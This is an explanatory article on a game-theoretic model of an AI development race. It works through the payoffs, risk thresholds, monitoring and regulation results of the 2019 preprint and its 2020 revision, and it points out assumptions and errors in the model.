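# The Han–Pereira–Lenaerts evolutionary game model of safety and surveillance in an AI race

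## Origins of the model and how the race game works (2018–2019)

The Han–Pereira–Lenaerts model is a game-theoretic model of competition among developers of artificial intelligence (AI), each of whom can follow safety precautions or skip them to go faster. Its authors are The Anh Han of Teesside University in England, Luís Moniz Pereira and Francisco C. Santos in Lisbon, and Tom Lenaerts in Brussels. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), a preprint dated 26 July 2019, examines when competing developers follow precautions voluntarily and when they need outside pressure. The answer depends largely on how long the race lasts and how likely skipping precautions is to cause a disaster. A January 2020 revision, retitled *To regulate or not*, kept the game described below.

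### From a grant to a game

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, funded the work. Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, announced ten grants from a donation by Elon Musk, including $224,747 for Han. The project was concerned about regulating too much even before the model existed. Its abstract, on the page for the Future of Life Institute's *Incentives for Safety Agreement Compliance in AI Race* (2023), gives the aim as finding incentives that would secure compliance with safety agreements "without undue restrictions that would slow down development".

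Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, three of the model's four authors, set out their plan in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, presented at a conference on AI, ethics and society in Honolulu in January 2019. They complained that very few people had modelled an AI race, and discussed one earlier attempt in particular.

That attempt, in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), was a one-shot game. Each of n teams chooses once how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability, a random number between 0 and μ, minus its care. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with a probability equal to the team's care and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of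 choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that slightly reduces its care raises its chance of winning by the reduction divided by μ. Winning rather than losing is worth e times the care level. But the reduction also raises the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when care equals μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en) as long as μ is smaller than en. If μ and e are both 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities and rises when they learn about them.

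Han, Pereira and Lenaerts objected that teams in the model cannot adapt over time and that it includes no incentives that might change their behaviour. A reader in an online thread about the paper, *AI arms race*, similarly argued that the model allows only a single choice at the start, although a lab may become far more careful once its leaders believe that their current work could be catastrophic.

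In a repeated game, developers earn money during the race and can react to a rival's last move, and the modeller can vary the race's length. Imitation explains how developers choose their strategies. They copy what has worked for others, so they don't need to calculate an equilibrium. But the model drops enmity, unequal capability and intermediate degrees of care.

The model also limits the harm from a disaster to the reckless developer, which loses its gains, whereas in the 2013 model every team is left with nothing. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts argued that the risk in an AI race is more individual than in climate change, where everyone bears it together. Elsewhere in the same agenda, they also planned for disasters in which all teams lose. The payoffs exclude people outside the race, and "social welfare" means only the developers' average payoff.

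### One round

Two developers race to complete W development steps. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions (SAFE) or skips them (UNSAFE). SAFE costs c and advances the developer one step, while UNSAFE costs nothing and advances the developer s steps, where s is greater than 1. A developer who always skips the precautions therefore finishes in W/s rounds. With W = 100 and s = 1.5, that is about 67 rounds instead of 100.

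Each round, developers split the market revenue b in proportion to their speeds. The developer who finishes first also wins a prize B, and developers who tie for first share it.

UNSAFE play carries two risks. The first is a disaster in which the developer loses its gains. This happens with probability p_r to a developer that always plays UNSAFE, and with probability p_r/2 to one that does so half the time. The second is being caught. In each round, a monitor catches an UNSAFE developer with probability p_fo, and customers then refuse its product for that round. The developer loses only that round's revenue and keeps its speed and its claim on the prize, so this kind of monitoring can have little effect in a race where the prize is most of the money.

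The payoffs for one round, to the developer named in the row, are these:

| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | b/2 − c | (1 − p_fo)·b/(s + 1) + p_fo·b − c |
| UNSAFE | (1 − p_fo)·s·b/(s + 1) | (1 − p_fo²)·b/2 |

Two SAFE developers split the market evenly, and each pays c for its precautions. A SAFE developer facing an UNSAFE one still pays c and gets the slower developer's share of the market, 1/(s + 1), or the whole market if the monitor catches its rival. The UNSAFE developer gets the larger share, s/(s + 1), if it isn't caught. When both play UNSAFE, a developer gets half the market if neither is caught and all of it if only its rival is, so its expected payoff is (1 − p_fo²)·b/2.

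Han and colleagues mostly use b = 4 and c = 1, often with s = 1.5. Without monitoring, SAFE then earns 1 against SAFE and 0.6 against UNSAFE, while UNSAFE earns 2.4 against SAFE and 2 against UNSAFE. Han and colleagues do not print this arithmetic. UNSAFE is better whatever the rival does, and two UNSAFE developers do better than two SAFE ones, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual restraint beats mutual defection. Because the market is a fixed sum and precautions only add a cost, developers in an unmonitored round can gain from being safe together only by avoiding the disaster. With monitoring at p_fo = 0.5, the best reply to an UNSAFE rival is SAFE, which earns 1.8, compared with 1.5 for UNSAFE.

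### A whole race

The model has three strategies. AS always plays SAFE and AU always plays UNSAFE. CS, the conditionally safe strategy, plays SAFE in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move, like tit-for-tat, which sustains cooperation in many repeated games.

Write π_SS, π_SU, π_US and π_UU for the four entries of the table above, with the developer's own move first. The average payoffs per round over a full race are then:

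| | Against AS | Against AU | Against CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS | B/(2W) + π_SS | π_SU | B/(2W) + π_SS |
| AU | (1 − p_r)(sB/W + π_US) | (1 − p_r)(sB/(2W) + π_UU) | (1 − p_r)[sB/W + (s/W)π_US + (1 − s/W)π_UU] |
| CS | B/(2W) + π_SS | (s/W)π_SU + (1 − s/W)π_UU | B/(2W) + π_SS |

When two developers each follow AS or CS, both play SAFE throughout, finish after W rounds and share the prize. An AU developer beats either type because it needs only W/s rounds. Its prize is therefore worth sB/W per round, or half that when two AU developers tie. Against AU, a CS developer plays SAFE for one of the W/s rounds and UNSAFE for the rest. However long the race, it loses the whole prize because it never makes up the ground lost in that one SAFE round.

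The payoff entry for a CS developer facing AU has no factor for the risk of disaster, even though CS plays UNSAFE nearly all the time in that pairing. It should have one under the preprint's rule that risk grows with the share of UNSAFE moves. In the preliminary version in the research agenda, only the winning team can lose its gains, and CS does not win, which may explain the omission. The omission hardly matters in short races, where the prize is far larger than the revenue at stake, but it substantially overstates CS's payoff in long races, where nearly all the gains come from revenue.

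Here is the same matrix with the values that Han and colleagues use for one of their short races (B = 10,000, W = 100, s = 1.5, p_fo = 0.5, p_r = 0.75). The formulas are theirs, the sums are not in the preprint:

| | Against AS | Against AU | Against CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS | 51.0 | 1.8 | 51.0 |
| AU | 37.8 | 19.1 | 37.9 |
| CS | 51.0 | 1.5 | 51.0 |

Developers average a payoff of 51 if all of them are safe and 19.1 if all are reckless. Each developer does better by matching its rival's behavior, so either behavior sustains itself once it is widespread, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one developers will end up with.

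### How a strategy spreads

The model uses evolutionary game theory, which biologists first developed to study contests between animals. It represents a population of Z developers (100 in the preprint), each with a fixed strategy. A developer's success is its average payoff against all the others, so it depends on how many of them are safe and how many are reckless at the time.

Now and then one developer compares its payoff, f_A, with the payoff, f_B, of another developer chosen at random. It switches to the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))), a formula known as the Fermi rule. The chance of switching is one half at equal payoffs and approaches 1 as the other's lead grows. The number β sets how strongly payoffs affect the chance of switching. With β = 0.01, the preprint's usual value, a developer has a 73% chance of copying one whose payoff is 100 higher. With β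 = 0, the chance is one half whatever the payoffs.

Imitation alone can't bring back a strategy that has died out, so developers also switch strategies at random. These switches are so rare that a new strategy either dies out or takes over the whole population before the next random switch. The population is therefore almost always all AS, all AU or all CS.

The key quantity is then the fixation probability, the chance that a single adopter of strategy A converts a whole population of B. Let r_k be the probability of losing an adopter divided by the probability of gaining one when there are k adopters. Under the Fermi rule, r_k equals e^(−β(P_A − P_B)), where P_A and P_B are the two strategies' average payoffs when there are k adopters. The fixation probability is 1/(1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + … + r₁r₂⋯r_(Z−1)). If payoffs make no difference, every ratio is 1 and the fixation probability is 1/Z, or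 1% among 100 developers.

These probabilities determine how the population moves between its three uniform states. They also determine the stationary distribution, which is the share of time the population spends in each state over the long run. For the race in the last table, Han and colleagues report that the population spends 81% of its time in AU, 10% in AS and 9% in CS.

There is also a shortcut that needs no simulation. Strategy A is risk-dominant over B if a lone A is more likely to take over a population of B than the other way round. In a large population this holds, whatever the value of β, when

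(A against A) + (A against B) > (B against A) + (B against B).

Both sums give the two kinds of opponent equal weight because a takeover passes through every mixture, from one adopter to nearly all, and on average a developer meets each kind about equally often. In the example, AS scores 51 + 1.8 = 52.8 and AU scores 37.8 + 19.1 = 56.9. AU is therefore risk-dominant, even though developers earn well under half as much when everyone plays AU (19.1) as when everyone plays AS (51).

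### A hundred developers or five

The model assumes a large population of developers. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, describes "a population of 100 development teams", which may be companies or nations. The frontier of AI has only a handful of firms, and it isn't obvious that they choose their safety policies by looking at a random competitor's profits. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023), a later extension of the model, acknowledges that barriers to entry may keep the number of companies low in the most lucrative and risky domains, but it still uses a population of 50.

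One reply is that the large population of developers exists but is spread over many races. The Conversation's *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough* describes "hundreds of 'AI races'" towards different goals, from digital marketing to military hardware, and developers could learn from races other than their own. This reply seems fair for applied AI, but it is much weaker for a race among a few firms towards the most powerful systems.

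The objection weakens some results more than others. Two of them only compare payoffs and don't involve a population. All-safe play has a higher payoff than all-reckless play (51 versus 19.1), and each strategy is the best reply to itself. Two firms that chose by calculation and had never copied anyone would face the same two equilibria.

The risk-dominance test is also an inequality between payoffs, but its link to takeovers relies on a large population. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, proved an exact version for any population size Z under the same kind of imitation. It multiplies the two like-against-like payoffs by 1 − 2/Z before making the same comparison. The correction is needed because a developer cannot race against itself. In a short race with s = 1.5 and a prize much larger than the revenue, AS is favoured over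 AU when the disaster risk exceeds 0.78 for 100 developers, or 0.85 for five (a calculation in neither paper). With only two developers, the like-against-like payoffs drop out and the test compares only a safe developer that loses with an unsafe one that wins, so AS is never favoured unless disaster is certain. Safety therefore fares worse in the model when there are fewer developers, at least while they imitate one another.

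The large-population test can also be interpreted without assuming that firms imitate each other. Antal and colleagues explain that the risk-dominant strategy is the less risky choice for a player who doesn't know what the other will do. In the example, a firm that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or reckless expects 26.4 from AS and 28.5 from AU, so it will cut corners. A handful of firms, unlike a hundred blind imitators, can talk to each other and agree on the better equilibrium, but the basic game leaves that possibility out.

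The long-run frequencies, however, depend on population size and β. In the example with only AS and AU, the fixation formula implies that a population of 100 developers spends about 92% of the time in AU and a population of five about 60%, because chance matters more in a small group. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the figure for five developers to nearly 99%. Nobody has measured β for AI companies, so a frequency such as the preprint's 81% is poor evidence of how often real firms would cut corners, though it is better evidence of which way imitation pushes them.

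## The July 2019 preprint: when safety holds without enforcement

Han and colleagues draw their main results from two extremes. In a short or "near" race, the prize per round, B/W, is far larger than the market revenue per round, b. In a long or "distant" race, B/W is negligible compared with b. With a prize of 10,000 and revenue of 4 per round, the two are equal at 2,500 rounds. Because the distinction depends on the ratio of B/W to b, a race for a small prize in a rich market is "long" even if it ends soon.

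### Two thresholds in a short race

When the prize is nearly all the money, revenue and the cost of precautions drop out of the comparison. Two safe developers each earn B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe ones finish s times sooner, so each earns s times as much per round, but only with probability 1 − p_r. The developers do better if all of them are safe when

B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) · sB/(2W), which simplifies to p_r > 1 − 1/s.

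Whether safety spreads is a separate matter, which depends on risk dominance. AS earns B/(2W) against AS and nothing against AU, which always reaches the prize first. AU earns (1 − p_r) · sB/W against AS and half that against AU. AS is therefore risk-dominant when

B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) · 3sB/(2W), which simplifies to p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

CS has the same threshold, since it also loses the prize to AU.

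If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5), the thresholds for the risk of disaster are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, developers cut corners and earn more by doing so, and Han and colleagues warn that preventing this would be over-regulation. Their calculation doesn't include harm to anyone other than the developers. Above 0.78, safe behaviour spreads without outside incentives. Between the thresholds, developers imitate one another until all of them cut corners, although each would earn more if all were safe. The preprint calls for outside incentives in this range. If skipping precautions tripled a developer's speed, the range would run from 0.67 to 0.89.

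The lower threshold depends on how the model counts time. Payoffs are averages per round, so a prize won in 67 rounds is worth 1.5 times as much as the same prize won in 100. If payoffs were counted per race instead, two unsafe developers would share the same B as two safe ones but with an added chance of losing it, so unsafe development would not be better for the group at any level of risk. The upper threshold would be two-thirds, whatever the speed. Han and colleagues don't discuss this choice. Counting per round makes sense for developers who go straight on to another race, or who gain a lot from finishing early. It is harder to defend for a prize that can be won only once, and the warning about over-regulation in short races depends on counting per round.

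### One race at four levels of risk

Take the short race from the previous section, with b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, W = 100, B = 10,000 and p_fo = 0.5. Two safe developers earn 51 each. If a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the safe one earns 1.8 and the unsafe one 151.2(1 − p_r). Two unsafe developers earn 76.5(1 − p_r) each. At four levels of risk, the payoffs are:

| Disaster risk | Unsafe against safe | Unsafe against unsafe | Better for the developers | Risk-dominant |
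|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 121.0 | 61.2 | All unsafe | AU |
| 0.6 | 60.5 | 30.6 | All safe | AU |
| 0.75 | 37.8 | 19.1 | All safe | AU |
| 0.9 | 15.1 | 7.7 | All safe | AS |

The middle two rows are different games, although they look alike in the last two columns and Han and colleagues treat them as one case. Game theorists classify such games by the order of their four payoffs, as *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) does for social dilemmas in general. At a risk of 0.6, the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma. UNSAFE is the better reply to both a safe rival (60.5 against 51) and an unsafe one (30.6 against 1.8), yet both developers would prefer to be safe together. At 0.75, the race is a stag hunt, a coordination game in which a developer facing a safe rival does best to be safe too (51 against 37.8). The game changes at a risk of about 0.66, where 151.2(1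 − p_r) falls below 51.

Below 0.66, an agreement to be safe needs some penalty behind it, because each developer would gain by breaking it. Above 0.66, neither would gain, so each only needs to trust the other to keep it. Credible promises may therefore be enough in part of the range where imitation leads to recklessness, at least between developers who calculate their payoffs instead of imitating others.

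In Han and colleagues' calculations with β = 0.01, AU's share of the time falls from 81% at a disaster risk of 0.75 to 0% at 0.9, where AS and CS take half each. The switch is abrupt. With only AS and AU in the population, AU's share drops from about 92% at a risk of 0.75 to about 10% at 0.79. An analyst would have to know the risk of an AI disaster to within a few percentage points to predict which behaviour would win near the threshold, and nobody can estimate it that closely.

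### More than two teams

The preprint also lets N teams compete in a single race. (N is separate from the population size, Z.) The lower threshold stays at 1 − 1/s, because N safe teams and N unsafe teams split the prize in the same way. The upper one becomes

p_r > 1 − 1/(N · H_N · s), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

The formula follows from who gets the prize. Safe teams win only if all N teams are safe, and then each receives 1/N of the prize. Otherwise the unsafe teams split it equally, so one unsafe team gets the whole prize, two get half each, and so on down to 1/N each when all N are unsafe. The risk-dominance test adds up each strategy's payoffs over all these cases. The safe strategy's total is 1/N, and the unsafe strategy's total is s(1 − p_r)H_N, where s accounts for speed and 1 − p_r for the risk.

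| Teams in the race | N · H_N | Risk needed for safety to spread (s = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 29.3 | 0.98 |

With ten teams, safety spreads without enforcement only if reckless development is almost certain to end in disaster. Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one AU team, which then wins. For five teams, they calculate that the population spends 68% of its time in AU when the risk of disaster is 0.93, and 35% when it is 0.95.

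Agreements also become harder to keep with more teams. In a race of five, a team that breaks the agreement stands to win the whole prize instead of a fifth, so it gains by doing so until the risk reaches 0.87, compared with about 0.67 for two teams (the general formula, which is not in the preprint, is 1 − 1/(N·s)). The result depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes everything. If the second and third teams also got part of the prize, a single reckless rival would have less effect.

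### Long races and conditional safety

The preprint's conclusion about long races is more optimistic. Its abstract describes reciprocity in such races as "an efficient solution, even when monitoring of unsafe development is hard".

The prize is now too small to matter, so only the payoffs for a single round count. With the unmonitored payoffs given earlier (1 and 0.6 for SAFE, 2.4 and 2 for UNSAFE), AS is risk-dominant over AU when 1 + 0.6 > (1 − p_r)(2.4 + 2), which requires a disaster risk p_r above 0.64.

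CS does much better than AS against AU. After one round it copies its unsafe rival, so it earns 2 per round instead of 0.6 and holds AU's revenue to 2 instead of 2.4. The test is now 1 + 2 > (1 − p_r)(2 + 2), which holds when the risk is above 0.25. Most of the improvement comes from CS's own payoff, since copying raises it by 1.4 per round and lowers the rival's by only 0.4. CS also looks better here because its payoff leaves out the disaster risk.

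For any monitoring level, Han and colleagues give the condition for CS as

p_r > 1/2 − (b − 2c)/(2b(1 − p_fo²)).

Strong monitoring favours AS instead. An AS developer takes the whole market whenever the monitor catches its unsafe rival, while a CS developer that has turned unsafe in response can itself be caught. With these numbers, once the monitoring level passes about 0.39, AS needs a lower disaster risk than CS to be risk-dominant over AU. Above 0.49, AS is risk-dominant over AU even with no disaster risk, while CS needs a level above 0.71.

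The lower the disaster risk, the longer a race must be for safety to spread. At a monitoring level of 0.1 and a disaster risk of 0.75, the payoff formulas imply that CS is risk-dominant over AU in races of at least about 315 rounds, and that AS is risk-dominant over AU in races of at least about 775. If the risk is 0.6, these thresholds rise to roughly 2,900 and 22,000 rounds.

The preprint's population shares show a weaker effect than these thresholds suggest. In a race of a million rounds with a disaster risk of 0.75, the population still spends 20% of its time in AU when monitoring is 0.1 and 13% when it is 0.9, compared with 33% if all three strategies had identical payoffs. The effect is weak because payoffs in a long race differ by only 1 or 2 per round, and with β = 0.01 a lead of 1 raises the chance of being copied from 50% to 50.25%. With β = 0.1, the same formulas leave AU with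 less than 1% at the weaker monitoring level. The direction of the result therefore holds within the model, but its strength depends on β.

A more serious doubt is whether a disaster would wipe out past revenue. Han and colleagues assume that a disaster can happen only after all W steps are complete, but in their formulas it wipes out the revenue from every earlier round as well as the prize. If a disaster cost a developer only the prize, cutting corners would earn more than working safely in every round of an unmonitored long race, by 2.4 to 1 against a safe rival and 2 to 0.6 against an unsafe one. Neither AS nor CS would then be risk-dominant at any level of risk, so the claim that long races can be safe without enforcement depends on this retroactive loss. Such a loss is plausible if a disaster bankrupts the company or exposes it to huge claims for damages, but less plausible if the company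 has been paying out its profits for years.

### What monitoring does in the model

In the preprint's model, surveillance can deprive an unsafe developer of revenue but not of the prize. In the short race above, raising the monitoring level from 0 to 1 lowers the upper threshold only from 0.775 to 0.76. A developer caught in all 67 rounds still collects the prize of 10,000 if it escapes disaster. The weakness of monitoring in short races is therefore an assumption of the model, so the preprint is not evidence that inspecting AI companies is futile when the race is nearly over.

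The result is very different if a developer caught being reckless forfeits the prize. The least favourable case for safety is that nobody else collects it. In that case, a reckless developer with a detection risk of just over 2% per round would lose the prize in 78% of races, which would deter recklessness as much as a disaster risk of 0.78 does. Even weak surveillance would be enough in a short race if the penalty were large.

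Rivals, by contrast, always see each other's moves. CS copies its rival's last move even when p_fo is zero, although Han and colleagues introduce p_fo as the result of "institutional or peer monitoring". In the claim about reciprocity, "weak monitoring" therefore means that customers rarely learn of unsafe work while competitors always do. This is a common simplification. Perret and colleagues point out that models of reciprocity traditionally let a player know at once, and at no cost, whether its partner cooperated. In practice, a laboratory may find it hard to tell whether a competitor has skipped a safety test.

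In *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, Han, Perret and Powers (2020) studied a strategy similar to a version of CS that can react only after the monitor has exposed its rival. The setting is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Once the player trusts its partner, it stops checking every round and instead checks each round with probability p. If it catches the partner defecting, it goes back to checking every round. Their payoff formula implies that, with n rounds left, a defector can exploit this player for an average of (1 − (1 − p)^n)/p rounds, which is close to 1/p if n is large.

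In the AI race, a monitoring level of 0.1 would delay CS's reaction by about ten rounds, which is trivial in a race of a million steps that an unsafe developer finishes in about 667,000 rounds. With a monitoring level of 0.01 and only 1,000 steps, CS would stay safe for about 100 of the 667 rounds, a noticeable handicap. With no monitoring, CS would never react, so it would behave exactly like AS, and the disaster risk needed for safety to spread would rise from 0.25 to 0.64. The preprint's claim therefore holds under weak monitoring in a long race, but its results for CS with no monitoring require rivals to have some other source of information.

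Even with weak monitoring, reciprocity works as claimed only if one exposure changes how a CS developer treats its rival for the rest of the race. If the developer instead took every round without an exposure as a safe one and returned to SAFE, it would retaliate in only a tenth of the rounds at a monitoring level of 0.1. Safety would then spread only at a disaster risk above about 0.53, which is hardly better than the 0.56 that AS needs at the same level.

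*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. The firms find it harder to sustain a slower pace when they can't see each other's capabilities. The shared risk and the type of hidden information both differ from the preprint's set-up, but the result gives some independent support for treating CS's perfect view of its rival as a substantial assumption.

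### Announcing that AGI is near

Han and colleagues noted that their results for long races fit the view of researchers who think no action is needed because artificial general intelligence, AI that can do a broad range of intellectual tasks, is far off or impossible. For short races, they drew the opposite lesson, that action is needed. In a later article in The Conversation, members of the team called short races "AI sprints" and long ones "AI marathons", and said that the races due to end soonest would be the most important to regulate. That advice leaves out the disaster risk. By the preprint's thresholds, a sprint with a disaster risk of 0.2 or 0.9 needs no outside pressure.

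If the length of a race affects safety, people's beliefs about its length might too. Han and colleagues inferred that advertising AGI as about to arrive could speed up the race and reduce safety precautions. They saw this as support for earlier arguments, by Seth Baum and by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, that how people talk about an AI race can influence its course.

Suppose two developers face a disaster risk of 0.6 and a monitoring level of 0.1. If they expect the race to last a million rounds, SAFE has the higher payoff against a safe rival (1.0 compared with 0.87) and, narrowly, against an unsafe one (0.84 compared with 0.80). If an announcement convinces them that only 100 rounds remain, UNSAFE has the higher payoff against both a safe rival (60.9 compared with 51) and an unsafe one (30.8 compared with 0.84), even though the technology and its dangers haven't changed.

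The inference goes beyond the model, however, because the model's developers have no beliefs about W. They copy whatever earned more in past races, so a false announcement would not affect them. It could affect only developers who look ahead, and they might then give up precautions for a prize that was still a million rounds away.

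## "To Regulate or Not": what changed in 2020

Han and colleagues first posted the model as a preprint on 26 July 2019. On 16 January 2020 they replaced it with a revision titled *To regulate or not*, whose subtitle mentioned "the race for AI supremacy". The journal version appeared in November 2020 in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research (volume 69, pages 881–921), and its subtitle referred more cautiously to "an Idealised AI Race".

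The two boundaries for short races stayed the same through both revisions, but the emphasis moved from how to get developers to act safely to when regulation helps. The new conclusion for long races was that regulators should sometimes encourage developers to take more risk.

The revision also named the three ranges of disaster risk that the preprint had only numbered. In the compliance zone, safe behaviour is best for the group and spreads by imitation. In the innovation zone, unsafe speed is best for the group and spreads the same way. In the dilemma zone, the behaviour that spreads is not the one that is best for the group. For a short race with s = 1.5, the innovation zone ends at a risk of 0.33 and the compliance zone begins at 0.78. "Innovation" is a generous term here, because developers in this model can go faster only by skipping precautions.

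In the journal version, W became the average length of a race with no fixed finish line. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, describe the same set-up, in which the race continues after each round with probability ω and so lasts 1/(1 − ω) rounds on average. Developers can't know which round is the last. If the average is 100 rounds, ω is 0.99 and about 63% of races end within 100 rounds. The payoff formulas did not change, and an unsafe developer still always beats a safe one.

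Han and colleagues also became more careful about whether a race exists. In the journal abstract, they refer to "this alleged AI race" and cite the Thomas theorem, the sociological idea that a situation has real consequences if people believe it is real. They softened the January abstract's warning against "blindly imposing regulations", writing instead that regulating under all conditions of risk and timing may not have the expected effect.

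### When a long race is too safe

In 2019, Han and colleagues presented reciprocity as the solution for long races. "To Regulate or Not" showed in 2020 that reciprocity could also keep developers following safety precautions in long races where taking more risk would benefit society.

In a long race with b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and a monitoring level of 0.1, two safe developers earn 1 each per round. Two unsafe developers earn 1.98(1 − p_r) each, where p_r is the disaster risk, so they earn more than safe ones when p_r is below 0.495. CS becomes risk-dominant over AU at a p_r of 0.247. When p_r is between 0.247 and 0.495, imitation therefore leads developers to take precautions even though they would earn more if none of them did.

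At a risk of 0.4, for example, developers would earn an average payoff of 1.19 per round if all were unsafe. In Han and colleagues' simulation with β = 0.1, the population spends 13% of its time in AU, 17% in AS and 70% in CS, which lowers the average to about 1.02. They accordingly write in the journal abstract that some long races require "the promotion of risk-taking as opposed to compliance with safety regulations".

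The size of the gap depends on monitoring. With the same values of b, c and s, the formulas for a very long race give these thresholds:

| Monitoring level | Safety is better for the group above a risk of | AS is risk-dominant over AU above | CS is risk-dominant over AU above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.636 | 0.250 |
| 0.1 | 0.495 | 0.556 | 0.247 |
| 0.3 | 0.451 | 0.337 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | any risk | 0.167 |
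| 0.75 | any risk | any risk | any risk |

When monitoring is weak, only the conditionally safe strategy (CS) makes the population too safe. At detection probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5, the always safe strategy (AS) does too. At 0.75, safety is no longer excessive, because unsafe developers lose so much revenue that safe development earns more even with no disaster risk.

Han and colleagues have stated this advice inconsistently. They give it correctly in a box of policy lessons in the journal version, but one sentence in the discussion seems to reverse it. A similar sentence appears in *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development*, a later summary by Han, Santos and colleagues. After noting that monitoring confines unsafe behaviour in long races to cases of low risk, they write that such risk-taking "should be regulated for society's benefit", which most readers would take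 as a call to restrain it. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) say clearly that regulators should act to improve unsafe innovation, not compliance, in the dilemma zone of a long race.

### A corrected formula

The 2019 preprint contained an error in the condition for when safety is better for the group. To find what developers earn when all of them are unsafe, Han and colleagues should have used the payoff of an unsafe developer facing another unsafe one (π_UU). They used the payoff of an unsafe developer facing a safe one (π_US). The prize dominates short races, so the slip made no difference there. In long races it moved the boundary, and the 2020 versions correct it:

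2019: p_r > 1 − (b − 2c)(s + 1)/(2sb(1 − p_fo))

2020: p_r > 1 − (b − 2c)/(b(1 − p_fo²))

The correction lowers the boundary from 0.537 to 0.495 at a monitoring level of 0.1, but raises it from 0.167 to 0.333 at a level of 0.5. The range in which developers are too safe therefore narrows when monitoring is weak and widens when monitoring is moderate. The corrected formula also does not depend on speed, because two equally fast developers split the market evenly however fast they are.

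The new conclusion does not come from this correction. At a monitoring level of 0.1, the 2019 formulas already gave a range from 0.247 to 0.537 where safety spread even though recklessness had a higher payoff. Han and colleagues drew both boundaries in a figure but did not comment on the range between them.

### The risk that CS escapes

The case for promoting risk under weak monitoring depends on CS's payoff against AU, which omits the disaster risk. Among unsafe developers, a newcomer playing CS is in effect another unsafe developer, but immune to disaster. At a disaster risk of 0.4, it earns 1.98 per round while the developers around it average 1.19, so they copy it. Once CS is common, CS developers mostly meet each other and play SAFE.

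The journal version kept the rule that a developer's risk grows with its own unsafe moves, so CS should bear almost the full risk when it faces AU. Its payoff in a long race is then (1 − p_r)π_UU instead of π_UU, and the condition for it to be risk-dominant over AU changes from

π_SS > (1 − 2p_r)π_UU to π_SS > (1 − p_r)π_UU.

The second inequality is also the condition under which safety is better for the group. At a monitoring level of 0.1, CS's threshold therefore rises from 0.247 to 0.495, and the gap due to CS closes at every level of monitoring. Han and colleagues do not try this variation in a race where each developer bears only its own risk. The variation reverses the result of their simulation at a risk of 0.4. With the same β of 0.1, AU's share rises from 13% to about 72%. Regulators would not need to promote risk-taking, because developers would already be taking risks.

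A different rule might justify the exemption, one under which only the winner's safety omissions add to the risk of disaster. In their later paper on incentives, Han and colleagues write that the risk grows with omissions "by the winning team(s)", and Cimpeanu and colleagues use the same words. CS finishes just behind AU, so its omissions would not count. But Cimpeanu and colleagues add that when a disaster occurs, "risk-taking participants lose all their benefits", and CS, which skips precautions in every round but one, is surely a risk-taking participant. Exempting CS would make more sense if only the winner's product reached the market, but CS sells unsafe products throughout the race.

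Part of the dilemma remains after the correction. At a monitoring level of 0.5, AS spreads at any disaster risk, even though the group does better playing UNSAFE when that risk is below 0.333. The correction doesn't change this because AS never plays UNSAFE, so its payoff was not missing any disaster risk. AS does well because it takes the whole market whenever the monitor exposes its rival. With the usual values of b, c and s, AS still causes a gap between what spreads and what is best for the group at monitoring levels between about 0.18 and 0.71.

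### Disasters that hurt careful developers too

An appendix relaxes the assumption that a disaster harms only the developer that caused it. If an unsafe developer causes a disaster, a rival loses a fraction γ of its gains. With γ = 0 the rival loses nothing, as in the main model, and with γ = 1 it loses all its gains.

In a short race this changes almost nothing, because a safe developer that has lost the prize has little left to lose. In a long race, the condition for CS to be risk-dominant over AU becomes

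p_r > (1 − π_SS/π_UU)/(2 − γ).

When γ = 1, this is again the boundary for the group's interest, which is 0.495 at a monitoring level of 0.1. Full sharing makes CS bear the risk that the main model leaves out, but it does so by exposing CS to its rival's disaster.

In the January revision, Han and colleagues drew from this the odd-sounding conclusion that shared risk improves welfare in long races and reduces the need for regulation. The payoffs in an all-safe or all-unsafe population don't depend on γ, since neither contains a careful developer with a reckless rival. Sharing the harm only makes it harder for safe strategies to take over a reckless population, which counts as an improvement in the model wherever recklessness gives the group a higher payoff.

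They also reported that the dilemma zone shrinks and then disappears as γ rises, but their formula for AS does not support the claim that it disappears. At a monitoring level of 0.5 with γ = 1, AS is still risk-dominant over AU at any disaster risk, while the group does better with unsafe behavior when that risk is below 0.333.

### A market that does not grow

Adding teams widens the long-race dilemma because the N-team version assumes that all developers share the same market revenue b, however many there are, while each safe one pays the full cost c. Safety can therefore be the better outcome for the group only if b is greater than Nc. With the usual b = 4 and c = 1, four safe teams would earn nothing.

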